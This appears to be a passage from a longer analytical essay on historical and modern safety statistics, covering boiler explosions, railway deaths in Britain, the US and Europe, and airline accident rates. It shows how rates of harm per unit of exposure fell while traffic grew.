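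The causes of explosions are better evidence that inspection helped. Thomas Gray, who reviewed the official inquiries for the Board of Trade in the 1880s, found that most exploded boilers were unsound from age or corrosion, which an inspector can often detect. A boiler that exploded at Halifax in 1895, killing five men, had worn as thin as an old sixpence in places. Hartford's inspectors reported 8,420 dangerous defects in 1889 and condemned 478 boilers. Not all of those defects would have caused an explosion, since the whole United States had only 180 that year, but some of the repairs very probably prevented one.

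Emmott attributed five of the seven yearly explosions among inspected boilers to mistakes by the people running them, and thought inspection could have prevented only the other two. A similar breakdown for uninspected boilers, which Emmott did not give, would have been a good test of whether inspection was responsible for the gap. If it was, uninspected boilers should have had many more explosions from corrosion but about as many from operators' mistakes. More of both would have pointed to careless owners.

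An insurer could also find a fault and fail to get it repaired. Eleven insured boilers exploded together at Redcar in 1895 and killed twelve men. Speakers in the 1900 debate, recorded in Hansard, agreed that the insurer had warned the owner. One thought it had not insisted because it feared losing a customer, while another said its engineers had protested repeatedly but had no power to stop the boilers. Inspection probably prevented many explosions, but because of selection, the gap between the two groups overstates its effect.

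### The Acts of 1882 and 1890

The Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 required owners to report explosions and allowed the Board of Trade to investigate them, but did not require inspections. Its supporters hoped the prospect of an inquiry would persuade owners to have their boilers inspected. Emmott thought the inquiries had helped insurers a great deal in this way.

Yearly figures reproduced by Bartrip show no sudden fall in explosions. There were 118 in the three years before 1882 and 117 in the three years after. Deaths fell from 155 to 88, but 71 of the earlier deaths were in 1880. The new duty to report explosions may also have brought more small ones into the count, hiding a real improvement.

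Over a longer period, explosions fell from an average of 56 a year in 1866–75 to 39 in 1882–85 and 28.3 in 1888–97. The decline was 2.8 per cent a year up to the Act and 3.6 per cent a year afterwards. Chance could easily produce a difference of this size, because each rate is uncertain by about one percentage point. An Act of 1890 extended the law to ships, mines and domestic boilers, so the Board's totals before and after 1890 cover different sets of explosions and are not comparable.

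The Board's totals were hard to interpret. The 1882 Act defined a boiler so broadly that the term covered steam pipes, valves and engine cylinders, and the Act did not define an explosion. Over seventeen years the Board held an average of 69.9 inquiries a year, more than twice the number of explosions that insurers counted among steam-generating boilers. The total also depended on the weather. The Board investigated 27 explosions of hot-water boilers in churches and similar buildings in the hard winter of 1894–95, and none the following year.

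These definitions explain why two politicians could disagree completely about the trend. In 1895 Bryce told the Commons that about one boiler in 2,000 exploded each year, the same proportion as in 1871, which would make the decline rate d zero. Emmott's average of 28.3 explosions among 150,000 boilers is about one in 5,300. Bryce seems to have divided the Board's broad count of explosions by a narrow count of boilers. Emmott estimated that the legal definition covered at least 450,000 vessels, and the Board's 69.9 yearly cases among that many vessels is about one in 6,400.

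Emmott exaggerated in the other direction by also telling the House that explosions had fallen to a fifth or a sixth of their 1871 level. His own averages show that they had only halved.

### Growth and decline

The yearly growth in the number of explosions gives g − d even without a count of boilers. The midpoints of Emmott's two periods are 22 years apart:

g − d = ln(28.3 ÷ 56) ÷ 22 = −0.031, or −3.1 per cent a year

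Separating g from d requires the insurers' estimates, which Fressoz gives as 90,000 boilers in the 1860s and 120,000 in the late 1880s, about 23 years later:

g = ln(120,000 ÷ 90,000) ÷ 23 = 0.013, or 1.3 per cent a year

d = g + 3.1 = 4.4 per cent a year

If there were instead 80,000 boilers in the mid-1860s and 150,000 in 1900, g would be 1.8 per cent and d 4.9 per cent. The highest estimate from 1870, 200,000 boilers, would mean the number fell over the next thirty years, which is hard to believe because the use of steam was expanding. The decline rate for Britain was therefore probably between 4 and 5 per cent a year.

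Deaths per explosion also fell, unlike on the steamboats, from 1.1 in 1866–75 to 0.9 in 1881–85, although better reporting of minor explosions may account for the difference. Bartrip mentions several likely reasons for the falls in explosions and deaths. Mild steel began to replace wrought iron in 1865, and builders adopted stronger joints and machine riveting. Better medical care may have saved some of the injured. From 1880 the Employers' Liability Act made it easier for injured workers to claim compensation. Since these changes overlapped with the spread of inspection, it is impossible to tell from national totals how much each contributed.

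Boilers also grew larger, so each boiler-year produced more steam. Fitch describes plants replacing two boilers of 200 horsepower, or three of 125, with a single boiler of 400 to 500. If each boiler is as likely to explode as before, replacing three with one cuts the number of explosions by two-thirds but leaves the rate per boiler unchanged. Both g and d would therefore be higher if exposure were measured in horsepower instead of number of boilers.

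The number of explosions per year rose in France over the same decades, although the rate per boiler fell. Steam engines there increased from about 25,000 in the 1860s to 60,000 in the 1880s, and yearly explosions per 10,000 boilers fell from about 6 to 4.8. Taking the interval as twenty years, g was about 4.4 per cent and d about 1.1 per cent. In 1865 the government dropped its rules on boiler thickness and its yearly inspections, and it did not make inspection compulsory again until 1880. That might explain why the rate fell slowly, but two rough rates are too little evidence to show it.

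Fressoz also compares four countries in 1882–92. The last column divides deaths by explosions.

| Country | Explosions per 10,000 boilers a year | Deaths per 10,000 boilers a year | Deaths per explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 | 29 | 1.5 |
| United Kingdom | 4.9 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| France | 4.8 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Germany | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

The British figure implies about 59 explosions a year among 120,000 boilers. That is more than insurers counted, so the figure probably includes some of the pipe and valve explosions in the Board's count. On the insurers' count, British boilers were safer than French ones. Given the 288 deaths a year that Hartford recorded in 1886–89, the American figure implies only about 100,000 boilers. Even with twice as many boilers, the American explosion rate would have been double the British one. Hartford also counted explosions on locomotives and steamboats,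 which made up at least 30 of the 170 in 1880. Fressoz attributes part of the higher American rate to poorly supervised machinery in remote sawmills.

Germany and the United States have only one rate each, so d cannot be calculated for either. Hartford's totals of 170 explosions in 1880 and 180 in 1889 suggest that g and d were nearly equal in the United States, if newspapers reported the same share of explosions in both years.

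The effect of the American boiler code is also unknown. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published its rules for building stationary boilers in 1914, but there is no later explosion rate to compare with the one for 1882–92. Fitch reports that Hartford's inspectors found 15,116 dangerous defects in 1906 and 22,077 in 1915, but does not give the number of boilers they examined. In any case, most boilers in use in 1915 would have been built before the code.

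American figures from the 1990s still lacked the number of boilers in service, which is needed to calculate a rate. The National Board collects reports from boiler inspection authorities across North America. Its *The Trend of Boiler/Pressure Vessel Incidents* (1997) gives 2,612 incidents in 1995 and 2,087 in 1996. An incident can be any failure caused by faulty operation, materials or human error, and 1996 had only one injury for every 27 incidents. ACHR News' *Boiler Accident Reports* gives 23,338 accidents and 720 injuries for 1992 to 2001, with between 8 and 21 deaths a year.

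Boilers last for many years, so the number in service can hardly have dropped by a fifth between 1995 and 1996. The fall in incidents must mean either fewer failures per boiler or less complete reporting. Low-pressure steam boilers for heating had the most incidents every year, which the National Board attributed to there being more of them than any other type. Without the number of each type installed, nobody can tell whether they were also more likely to fail.

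## Railway deaths per journey and per passenger-mile

Railway companies knew from ticket sales how much people used their lines, and they reported passenger numbers to the government. Britain therefore has a railway accident rate from the 1850s, whereas estimates of how many boilers it had still differed by a factor of two in 1870.

### The British rate per journey

In February 1857 a member of Parliament asked whether the government would bring in a law to prevent railway accidents. Robert Lowe, vice-president of the Board of Trade, replied with the passenger and casualty figures below, which Hansard records.

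| Year | Passengers (millions) | Killed | Injured | Killed per 100 million passengers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1852 | 89 | 10 | 372 | 11.2 |
| 1853 | 102 | 16 | 280 | 15.7 |
| 1854 | 114 | 12 | 331 | 10.5 |
| 1855 | 118 | 10 | 311 | 8.5 |
| 1856 | 125 | 8 | 282 | 6.4 |

Lowe concluded that deaths and injuries were falling relative to traffic, so the government saw no need for a law. The deaths are weak evidence for this because there were so few, 56 in 548 million passenger journeys over the five years. A constant rate would have produced about 10 deaths in 1853 and 13 in 1856, and chance could easily explain the recorded 16 and 8. The fall in injuries from 4.2 to 2.3 per million passengers is better evidence, although a single collision could injure dozens of people and so change the rate considerably.

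Later figures are comparable only if they count the same kind of death. The Board of Trade's *Report upon the Accidents which have occurred on Railways* for 1856 lists 27 passenger deaths, 8 from causes beyond the passengers' control and 19 "from want of caution on their own part". Lowe's figures for deaths and injuries in 1856 match the first group exactly. J. Holt Schooling also counted only deaths from causes beyond the passengers' control in a 1903 article for *The Railway Magazine*. Farnworth's *Railway Statistics* reports Schooling's results, a risk of death of 1 in 17.9 million journeys for 1877–81 and 1 in 75.6 million for 1897–1901. Multiplying these risks by the number of passengers in each period gives about 162 deaths for the first and 73 for the second.

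| Period | Passengers (millions) | Deaths | Injuries | Journeys per death (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1852–56 | 548 | 56 | 1,576 | 9.8 |
| 1877–81 | 2,900 | 162 | 4,330 | 17.9 |
| 1897–1901 | 5,500 | 73 | 2,988 | 75.6 |

The midpoints of the first two periods are 25 years apart:

g = ln(2,900 ÷ 548) ÷ 25 = 0.067, or 6.7 per cent a year

d = ln(17.9 ÷ 9.8) ÷ 25 = 0.024, or 2.4 per cent a year

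Traffic grew much faster than the risk fell, so deaths almost tripled. Over the next 20 years the balance reversed:

g = ln(5,500 ÷ 2,900) ÷ 20 = 0.032, or 3.2 per cent a year

d = ln(75.6 ÷ 17.9) ÷ 20 = 0.072, or 7.2 per cent a year

Deaths fell by more than half while the number of journeys nearly doubled. The spread of block signalling, which stops two trains from being on the same stretch of line at once, and of continuous brakes, which act on every carriage, helped reduce the risk.

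Pooling the early years matters because the estimated decline depends heavily on the starting year. Up to 1877–81, the rate fell by 4.0 per cent a year if measured from 1853 alone, but by 0.6 per cent if measured from 1856. Farr's figures for 1866–68 offer a check on the pooled estimate. His 35 deaths a year included passengers whom the companies blamed for their own deaths. Excluding those deaths, the risk was between 1 in 11 million and 1 in 13 million, depending on whether season-ticket journeys are included. Either figure is consistent with a slow decline from the 1850s.

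A single accident distorts the figures for the middle period, 1877–81, even though they pool five years. In December 1879 the Tay Bridge in Scotland collapsed under a train, killing about 75 people, nearly half the period's deaths. Without that accident, the risk would have been about 1 in 33 million, and it would have fallen by 4.9 per cent a year before 1879 and 4.1 per cent a year afterwards. The apparent acceleration in the decline would have disappeared, although deaths would still have risen and then fallen.

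Injuries are a useful check on the death figures because the Tay Bridge collapse, which left no survivors, added nothing to the injury count. Injuries per journey fell by 2.6 per cent a year between the first two periods and by 5.1 per cent a year between the last two. Farnworth puts the final risk of injury at 1 in 1.2 million, but the counts he quotes give 1 in 1.8 million, which is the figure used here. The improvement therefore probably sped up, but by less than the deaths alone suggest. More complete reporting of injuries after the 1871 Act might also have hidden some improvement in the earlier period.

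### American deaths per passenger-mile

American statistics usually divide deaths by passenger-miles. Savage (1998), in *The Economics of Railroad Safety*, calculated most of the rates below from Interstate Commerce Commission figures going back to 1890. The rate for 1904 comes from the death and traffic figures in Webb's *The Economics Of Railroad Construction*. The rate for 1907 comes from the economic historian Mark Aldrich's book *Death Rode the Rails*, according to Engineering Ethics Blog's *Death Rode the Rails, Indeed* (2020).

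| Year or period | Passenger deaths per billion passenger-miles |
|---|---|
| 1890 | 24.1 |
| 1900 | 15.5 |
| 1904 | 20.1 |
| 1907 | 22 |
| 1910 | 10.0 |
| 1920 | 5.6 |
| 1930 | 2.0 |
| 1940 | 3.7 |
| 1946–59 | 1.6 |
| 1960–79 | 1.1 |
| 1980–96 | 0.7 |

Single years are unreliable here too. The rate fell by 0.5 per cent a year from 1890 to 1907, but by 4.4 per cent a year from 1890 to 1910. Webb considered 1904 abnormally bad, with 441 passenger deaths compared with 170 in 1895. Between 1904 and 1909, traffic grew by about a quarter and deaths fell by more than 40 per cent, which put the rate below 10 per billion passenger-miles. The rate was still low in 1910, at 10, so some of the improvement after 1907 may have been real, but two years are too few to establish a trend.

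According to the Commission's returns, traffic grew from 11.8 billion passenger-miles in 1890 to 32.3 billion in 1910, or 5.0 per cent a year (g). The death rate fell slightly more slowly, by 4.4 per cent a year (d), so passenger deaths rose from 286 to 324.

The death rate fell by about 4.3 per cent a year from 1910 to 1946–59, and then by 2.3 per cent a year to 1980–96. Savage averaged the post-war figures over long periods because passenger traffic had declined and major disasters had become rare. Because traffic shrank as well as the risk per mile, deaths fell faster than the death rate. Twelve passengers died on American trains in 1996, which Savage considered a bad year.

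*The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993), a history published by the Federal Railroad Administration, reprints an older series of yearly deaths and rates per train-mile from a trade journal. The rate was 0.97 deaths per million train-miles in 1888 and 0.98 in 1892, which suggests that nothing had changed. The series doesn't measure passenger safety, because about three-quarters of the people who died in those five years were railway employees.

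The 1892 rate is probably wrong. Dividing each year's deaths by its rate gives 832 million train-miles in 1891 but only 640 million in 1892, and traffic is unlikely to have dropped by almost a quarter in one year. If traffic had stayed at the 1891 level, the 1892 rate would have been 0.75. From 1883 to 1891, a period that avoids this problem, train-miles grew by 5.4 per cent a year and deaths per train-mile rose by about 1 per cent a year. The rate varied between 0.55 and 1.02 over those years, so the small rise means little, but there is no sign of steady improvement.

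The series also leaves out most deaths. McDonald reports that one in every 115 trainmen died at work in 1893, or about 1,560 men. That is more than twice the 627 deaths of all kinds in the 1892 figures, which probably cover only collisions, derailments and other accidents to trains.

### Why American trains were more dangerous

Schooling found that rail passengers in the United States were nearly eight times as likely to be killed or injured as those in Britain. According to Farnworth, Schooling warned that American passengers made longer journeys, and that it was unclear whether the American returns covered only accidents beyond the passengers' control. Longer journeys would make the gap smaller per mile, but it was probably still wide. If British journeys around 1900 averaged 9.6 miles, as they had in 1867, about 1.4 passengers died per billion passenger-miles on British railways from causes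 beyond the passengers' control. The American rate in 1900 was 15.5. It would still be about 13 without passengers who died jumping on or off trains, if they made up about a sixth of the deaths, as they did in 1904.

Aldrich explains American railway safety in economic terms. As the Engineering Ethics Blog summarises it, companies treated safety as an expense that had to earn a return. They liked block signals because these let more trains use the same track as well as preventing collisions. They were much less willing to buy automatic train control, which applies the brakes if a driver misses a signal. In 1922 the Interstate Commerce Commission ordered large companies to install it on at least one passenger line, and by 1930 they had spent $26 million equipping more than 15,000 miles of track. Aldrich found that automatic train control made almost no difference to safety and did not improve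 productivity. During the Depression the Commission granted many companies' requests to reduce or remove it.

The same reasoning helps explain the gap with Britain. Schooling calculated that about 12 trains a day passed over an average mile of American railway, compared with 50 in Britain. A second track or a set of signals costs about the same however many trains use it, so the cost per train would have been about four times as high on an average American line as in Britain. An investment that paid for itself on a busy British line could easily lose money in the United States.

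Savage traces the number and severity of early American railway accidents to cheap construction by companies that had too little capital and built quickly to claim land grants. Their lines had sharp curves, steep gradients and poor wooden bridges. Their light wooden carriages crushed into one another in collisions, and the stoves and kerosene lamps inside could set fire to the wreckage. No American train wreck killed more than six people before 1853, when a series of wrecks killed 234.

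American companies did adopt safety measures that saved capital. In the Board of Trade report for 1856, British inspectors admired the New York and Erie Railroad's use of the telegraph to direct trains. A dispatcher tracked every train on a board and, when one ran late, telegraphed the crews to change where trains would pass. The railroad's superintendent said the telegraph let him run more traffic on a single track than he could run on two without it. But not every company paid for a telegraph, and Savage notes that head-on collisions remained a problem into the 1880s.

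This explanation is most convincing for equipment that companies could weigh against their own losses, and less convincing where most of the harm fell on people they did not have to compensate, such as many of their workers.

### Deaths that the passenger rate leaves out

The Board of Trade counted 281 deaths on the railways of Great Britain and Ireland in 1856. The figure Lowe gave Parliament covered 8 of them, less than 3 per cent. The table shows the full count alongside American figures from Webb and Savage.

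| People killed | Britain and Ireland, 1856 | United States, 1904 | United States, 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 27 | 441 | 12 |
| Railway workers | 142 | 3,632 | 42 |
| Trespassers | 67 | 5,105 | 471 |
| Others, including people at level crossings | 45 | 868 | 514 |
| Total | 281 | 10,046 | 1,039 |

Counting only deaths from causes beyond the victim's control excluded many workers as well as trespassers and careless passengers. British companies attributed 112 of the 142 workers' deaths to the men's own misconduct or lack of caution. Twelve of those men died while coupling or uncoupling moving vehicles. Yet the same Board of Trade report describes the coupling system as defective and a frequent cause of accidents to staff. It recommends an automatic connection, while acknowledging that altering so many vehicles would be very expensive. A count that excluded these deaths as the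 workers' own fault would have hidden much of the benefit of safer couplings.

American trainmen faced the same danger, and in 1893 the U.S. Congress required automatic couplers. According to McDonald, 310 trainmen died in coupling accidents that year, or 17.3 per 10,000 employed, compared with 198, or 7.0 per 10,000, in 1908. Over those 15 years the number of trainmen grew by 3.0 per cent a year, while the death rate fell by 6.0 per cent a year. But deaths had already dropped to 181 in 1894, and the Interstate Commerce Commission gave companies until August 1900 to comply fully, so the law cannot explain the whole fall. The injury rate followed the introduction of automatic couplers more closely. It fell from 346 per 10,000 trainmen in 1894 to 109 in 1902, then stayed near or above that level until 1908.

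Death rates for passengers and for other groups can move in opposite directions. Savage reports that American passenger deaths per mile were lower in 1980–96 than in 1960–79, while trespasser deaths per train-mile rose by 19 per cent between 1960 and 1996. Railway workers' deaths per hour worked rose by 16 per cent during the 1960s before falling again. Between 1920 and 1996 the rate for workers fell by an average of 2.4 per cent a year, more slowly than the passenger rate.

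The death rate at level crossings can rise or fall depending on the denominator. Between 1920 and 1970, deaths at crossings in the United States rose by 83 per cent per train-mile but fell by 93 per cent per road vehicle, as each train came to meet far more cars. A railway might use the rate per train-mile to decide which crossings to close, but the rate per vehicle would be more useful to a motorist.

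Comparisons between countries also depend on what the trains carry. *The economics of railway safety* (Evans, 2013) gives rates for the 2000s of 5.8 passenger deaths per billion train-kilometres in the United States and 17.1 in Great Britain. The lower American rate does not mean that American trains were safer for passengers, because freight trains ran 88 per cent of American train-kilometres, while passenger trains ran 89 per cent of British ones. Adding all other accidental deaths reverses the order, with 725 per billion train-kilometres in the United States and 138 in Britain. Most of the difference came from trespassers and level crossings, which are much more common in the United States.

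Even the number of trespasser deaths depends on how officials classify them. In the 1990s British authorities recorded about 260 deaths a year from trespass and suicide, and classed 49 per cent of them as trespass. They counted a death as suicide only when a coroner said so. In the following decade the rail industry's safety body began to use wider criteria for suspected suicide. The combined total hardly changed, but the trespass share dropped to about 18 per cent. Recorded trespasser deaths therefore fell by more than 60 per cent, almost entirely because of the new definition.

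### Fatal train accidents since 1967

The best British series for recent decades counts fatal collisions, derailments and overruns on the main line. It includes staff deaths but is close to the Victorian definition, because seven of the eight deaths Lowe gives for 1856 happened in accidents to trains. *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (Evans, 2020) gives the counts and train-kilometres, which are combined here into longer periods.

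| Period | Fatal accidents | Train-kilometres (billions) | Fatal accidents per billion train-kilometres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967–76 | 39 | 4.43 | 8.8 |
| 1977–86 | 21 | 4.12 | 5.1 |
| 1987–96 | 16 | 4.28 | 3.7 |
| 1997–2006 | 4 | 5.08 | 0.8 |
| 2007–16 | 1 | 5.64 | 0.2 |
| 2017–19 | 0 | 1.76 | 0 |

Andrew Evans, a transport statistician at Imperial College London, estimates such trends with a simple model:

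expected accidents in year t = α × train-kilometres in year t × exp(βt)

Here α sets the overall level and β is the yearly change in the logarithm of the rate, so β equals −d. He models accidents as random events, so he can include years with no accidents and calculate how uncertain the trend is. For Britain from 1967 to 2019 he found a decline of 7.4 per cent a year, with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. His earlier estimate, for 1967 to 2003, was 5.5 per cent a year. The additional years included a long run without a fatal accident, which made the fitted decline steeper.

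The 81 accidents killed 321 people, or about four each. Evans found no significant trend in that average over time, so the decline in expected deaths came from fewer accidents. Just under half of the accidents killed one person, while the worst three killed 115 people in total. Fatal collisions between trains and road vehicles, which Evans analysed separately, fell by only 3.8 per cent a year per train-kilometre, and most of those killed were in the road vehicles.

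The fitted curve gave an expected 0.174 fatal train accidents a year for 2019. Britain has had at least three since then. The 2020 derailment at Carmont, which killed the driver, the conductor and a passenger, was the first fatal train accident in 13 years, according to RSSB's *Annual Health and Safety Report 2024/25*. At Talerddig in October 2024, a train that should have waited in a passing loop entered a single line and hit another train head-on. One passenger died after striking a table, according to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026).

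The third accident happened at Elstow, near Bedford, on 19 June 2026. A train passed a red signal at 58 miles per hour and hit another that had stopped unexpectedly, according to White's *Interim report released on Elstow train collision in Bedfordshire*. The driver died and more than 160 of the estimated 257 people on board were hurt. Nine people were in a critical condition the next day, according to Associated Press' *UK police probe cause of train collision that killed driver* (2026). A rate of passenger deaths would leave out this accident.

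Evans's estimated frequency for 2019 implies about 1.1 fatal accidents between January 2020 and June 2026. Three or more would happen by chance about one time in ten. The recent accidents are therefore weak evidence that the rate has stopped falling, but they suggest that the long run without a fatal accident made the railway look safer than it was.

Passengers in Britain made about 7.9 billion rail journeys between April 2020 and March 2026, based on figures quoted by Farnworth and published in the Office of Rail and Road's *July 2026 newsletter* (2026) and its other releases. Two passengers died in train accidents in that period, or about one per 4 billion journeys. The risk per journey has fallen by about 3.2 per cent a year since 1897–1901.

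With only two deaths, the true risk could be several times higher or lower. The unit has also changed slightly. The Office of Rail and Road's *Passenger rail usage* (2026) counts a trip with one change of train as two journeys, and can also count a trip twice if the passenger splits it between two tickets. The average journey was about 23 miles in 2025–26, more than twice the 1867 figure, so the risk per mile has fallen faster than the risk per journey.

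Most deaths on British railways still fall outside these figures. In the year to March 2025, one passenger was killed at Talerddig, while 17 trespassers died and 293 people died by suicide or suspected suicide on the main line, according to the Office of Rail and Road's *Rail safety* (2025). In its *Annual report of health and safety on Britain's railways* (2026), the regulator singled out the death of a track worker at Radlett and an increase in deaths at level crossings.

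### Europe since 1990

Evans has applied the same model to the European Union, Britain, Norway and Switzerland. According to his summary on the website of PACTS, a British transport safety council, fatal collisions and derailments per train-kilometre fell by 5.6 per cent a year between 1990 and 2019 (95 per cent confidence interval 4.2 to 7.1 per cent). The estimated rate in 2019 was 0.85 per billion train-kilometres. That implied about 3.9 accidents and 16 deaths a year, although 2019 had two accidents and nine deaths.

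In his working paper, Evans found that the mix of accident causes had not changed and concluded that safety had improved in all areas. In the published version, however, the share of accidents caused by trains passing signals at danger fell from 40 per cent in 1990–99 to 21 per cent in 2010–19, according to ETSC's *European rail accident rate declined by 80% since 1990* (2021). He attributed the fall to systems that stop a train automatically. His earlier counts support the later conclusion, since passed signals caused 41 per cent of accidents with a known cause in the 1990s and 32 per cent in 2000–10. If he is right about these systems, they helped modern European railways more than Aldrich thought automatic protection had helped American ones in the 1920s.

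Train accidents account for about 3 per cent of railway deaths in Europe excluding suicides, and about 1 per cent including them, according to Evans (2022) in *Rail Safety*. But a single disaster can kill more people than train accidents are expected to kill across the whole continent in three years. The collision at Tempi in Greece in February 2023 killed 57, according to The Independent's *Spain train crash*.

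Recent death totals also need to be adjusted for traffic. Railway accidents killed 687 people in the European Union in 2020, then the lowest figure on record, according to The Week's *How safe is train travel?*. Deaths rose by 23 per cent between 2021 and 2023, but Eurostat attributes the increase to traffic returning after the pandemic.

### Growth and decline

British train-kilometres grew from 0.45 billion a year in 1967–71 to 0.59 billion in 2017–19, an average of 0.5 per cent a year. Evans's totals for Europe imply growth of 0.9 per cent a year between 2006–09 and 2019, but actual growth was lower because the later total includes countries that the earlier one leaves out.

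| Series | Harm and exposure | g, per cent a year | d, per cent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1852–56 to 1877–81 | Passenger deaths per journey | 6.7 | 2.4 |
| Britain, 1877–81 to 1897–1901 | Passenger deaths per journey | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| United States, 1890 to 1910 | Passenger deaths per passenger-mile | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| Britain, 1967 to 2019 | Fatal train accidents per train-kilometre | 0.5 | 7.4 |
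| Europe, 1990 to 2019 | Fatal train accidents per train-kilometre | under 0.9 | 5.6 |

Between 1852–56 and 1897–1901, British railway journeys grew by 5.1 per cent a year and the risk of death per journey fell by 4.5 per cent a year. Comparing these two periods directly avoids the distortion from the Tay Bridge disaster. The American figures for 1890 to 1910 are almost the same, although they compare two single years and use a different unit. Passenger deaths rose by about 0.6 per cent a year in both countries, even though train travel was far more dangerous in the United States.

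## Airline deaths per boarding and accidents per departure

Airlines know how many people board their flights, much as railways knew how many tickets they sold. Airlines carried about 16 times as many passengers in 2025 as in 1970, yet fewer passengers died.

### Deaths per boarding since 1968

Arnold Barnett, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has calculated deaths per boarding on scheduled flights worldwide. His *Aviation Safety* (2020) takes the series up to 2017. Barnett and Jan Reig Torra extended it to 2022 in a 2024 paper, which MIT News summarises in *Study*.

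| Period | Boardings per passenger death | Yearly decline in risk since the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 | |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 | 7.6% |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million | 5.5% |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 7.3% |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million | 10.7% |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million | 7.3% |

The risk fell 39-fold overall, or by 7 to 8 per cent a year. The fastest decline came in 2008–17, even though flying was already very safe. Barnett works with whole decades because single years vary widely. Twelve people died in 2017 and 473 in 2018, according to an earlier MIT News article.

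The risk of death per boarding kept falling during the pandemic. Gallagher's *Steady Improvement* (2024) puts it at 1 in 11.1 million from January 2018 to February 2020, and 1 in 17 million from then until the end of 2022, even though airlines had lost many experienced staff and hired replacements in a hurry.

Barnett counts deaths from both accidents and deliberate attacks, using the Flight Safety Foundation's accident database. The passenger numbers come mostly from the World Bank. They differ slightly from the number of boardings because a passenger who stays on the same flight number through an intermediate stop is counted only once, according to Our World in Data. Some airlines don't report, so officials estimate their traffic from past reports or timetables. These faults affect the estimated level of risk more than its trend, unless the share of unreported or multi-stop traffic has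 changed a lot.

The series leaves out deaths from infections caught on board. In a separate, rough estimate, Barnett and Reig Torra attribute about 4,760 deaths worldwide between March 2020 and December 2022 to Covid-19 transmission on aircraft, several times the number of passengers killed in crashes and attacks in all of 2018–22. They put the US toll at about 1,200 in the nine months before vaccines became widely available. Most of those US deaths would have been among people who caught the virus from someone infected on a flight, and a rate of deaths per boarding is a poor measure of such harm to others.

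### Miles, flights or boardings

Barnett (2007), in *Measure for Measure*, compared nine measures of airline safety then in use. He objected to deaths per mile, citing accident records. Of the fifteen scheduled domestic jet flights in the United States that had fatal accidents between 1987 and 2006, only one was cruising when the emergency began. The fifteen flights averaged 626 miles, compared with about 750 for all domestic jet flights. Flying from Montreal to Vancouver with stops at Toronto and Calgary is therefore about three times as risky as flying nonstop, but a rate per mile would make the two journeys look equally safe.

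Newer figures support him on accidents, but less clearly on deaths. In Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), cruising takes up 57 per cent of a typical 90-minute flight but accounted for only 10 per cent of fatal accidents in 2016–25. Those accidents caused 31 per cent of the deaths on board, so long flights may be somewhat riskier than short ones. Jet flights have also become longer, averaging 2.4 hours in 2025 compared with 2.0 over the whole period since 1959. Longer flights lower a rate per hour or per mile even if the risk of each flight stays the same.

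In 2007 Barnett preferred the death risk per flight, which is the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would not survive it:

death risk per flight = sum of the fractions of passengers killed in each crash ÷ number of flights

Each crash adds to the sum the fraction of passengers it killed, so a crash that kills everyone adds 1, however full the aircraft was, and one that kills 28 of 280 passengers adds 0.1. Counting deaths would give that second crash the same weight as one that killed all 28 people on a small aircraft, even though 90% of the passengers on the larger aircraft survived.

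Barnett later changed his mind about giving every flight equal weight, because passengers aren't spread evenly across flights and most of them are on the larger aircraft. His slides, *Airline Safety*, report that aircraft in fatal accidents in 2008–17 carried 62 passengers on average, compared with 102 for all flights. Weighting flights equally therefore exaggerates the danger to the average passenger. In the richest countries, the risk was 1 in 21.6 million per flight but 1 in 28.8 million per boarding. Deaths per boarding still have the drawback he noticed in 2007, that a crash counts for more if the aircraft happened to be full.

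For American airlines between 1987 and 2006, the yearly death risk per flight had a correlation of 0.56 with deaths per passenger and 0.41 with fatal accidents per departure. Fatal accidents were so rare that chance had a large effect on every yearly rate, so these modest correlations don't show that the measures disagree in the long run. The total number of accidents is a less reliable substitute for deaths, because it can rise while deaths fall. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, accidents on American domestic jets more than doubled, while those that killed over half the passengers fell by a factor of eight.

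### Fatal accidents per departure

Manufacturers and aviation organisations usually divide accidents by departures. The table gives fatal accidents in 2025 according to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO, a United Nations agency), the airlines' trade association IATA (2026), Boeing, and Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026).

| Publisher | What it covers | Flights (millions) | Fatal accidents | Per million flights |
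|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | Scheduled flights, aircraft over 5.7 tonnes | 38 | 4 | 0.11 |
| IATA | Scheduled, charter and cargo flights, jets and turboprops of at least 5.7 tonnes | 38.7 | 8 | 0.21 |
| Boeing | Jets over 27 tonnes | 33.1 | 3 | 0.09 |
| Airbus | Jets with more than 40 seats, and their cargo versions | 35.2 | 3 | 0.09 |

IATA's rate is about twice ICAO's, although the number of flights is almost the same. IATA's wider definition, which includes charter and repositioning flights, probably explains much of the difference.

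Boeing and Airbus both left the worst accident of 2025 out of their accident rates. An Air India Boeing 787 crashed after taking off from Ahmedabad in June, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. Both manufacturers exclude accidents of unknown cause, and investigators had not yet determined the cause of this one. As a result, Boeing counts 67 deaths on board in 2025 instead of 308. Boeing adds such accidents once investigators classify them, but this can take years. It added a 2016 EgyptAir crash only recently. The latest rates from both manufacturers are therefore likely to rise.

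The trend is clearer over longer periods. In Boeing's data, which cover only jets, the fatal accident rate fell by 60 per cent between 2006–15 and 2016–25, or about 9 per cent a year, while departures rose by 22 per cent. IATA, which also counts turboprops, reports one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–25, so its rate fell by about 5 per cent a year.

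IATA's rate for all accidents, 1.32 per million flights in 2025, is less useful for measuring progress. An event can qualify as an accident if repairs cost more than $1 million, and IATA has not adjusted this threshold for inflation since 2005, so milder damage now counts. This hides some of the improvement in safety.

### Why the two rates can move apart

The death rate per boarding and the fatal accident rate per departure are connected by arithmetic:

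deaths per boarding = fatal accidents per departure × deaths per fatal accident ÷ passengers per departure

As with larger steamboats, larger aircraft have more deaths per accident but also carry proportionally more passengers, so aircraft size alone changes neither deaths per boarding nor accidents per departure. The two rates move differently when more of the people on board survive accidents, or when the aircraft that crash are unusually large or small.

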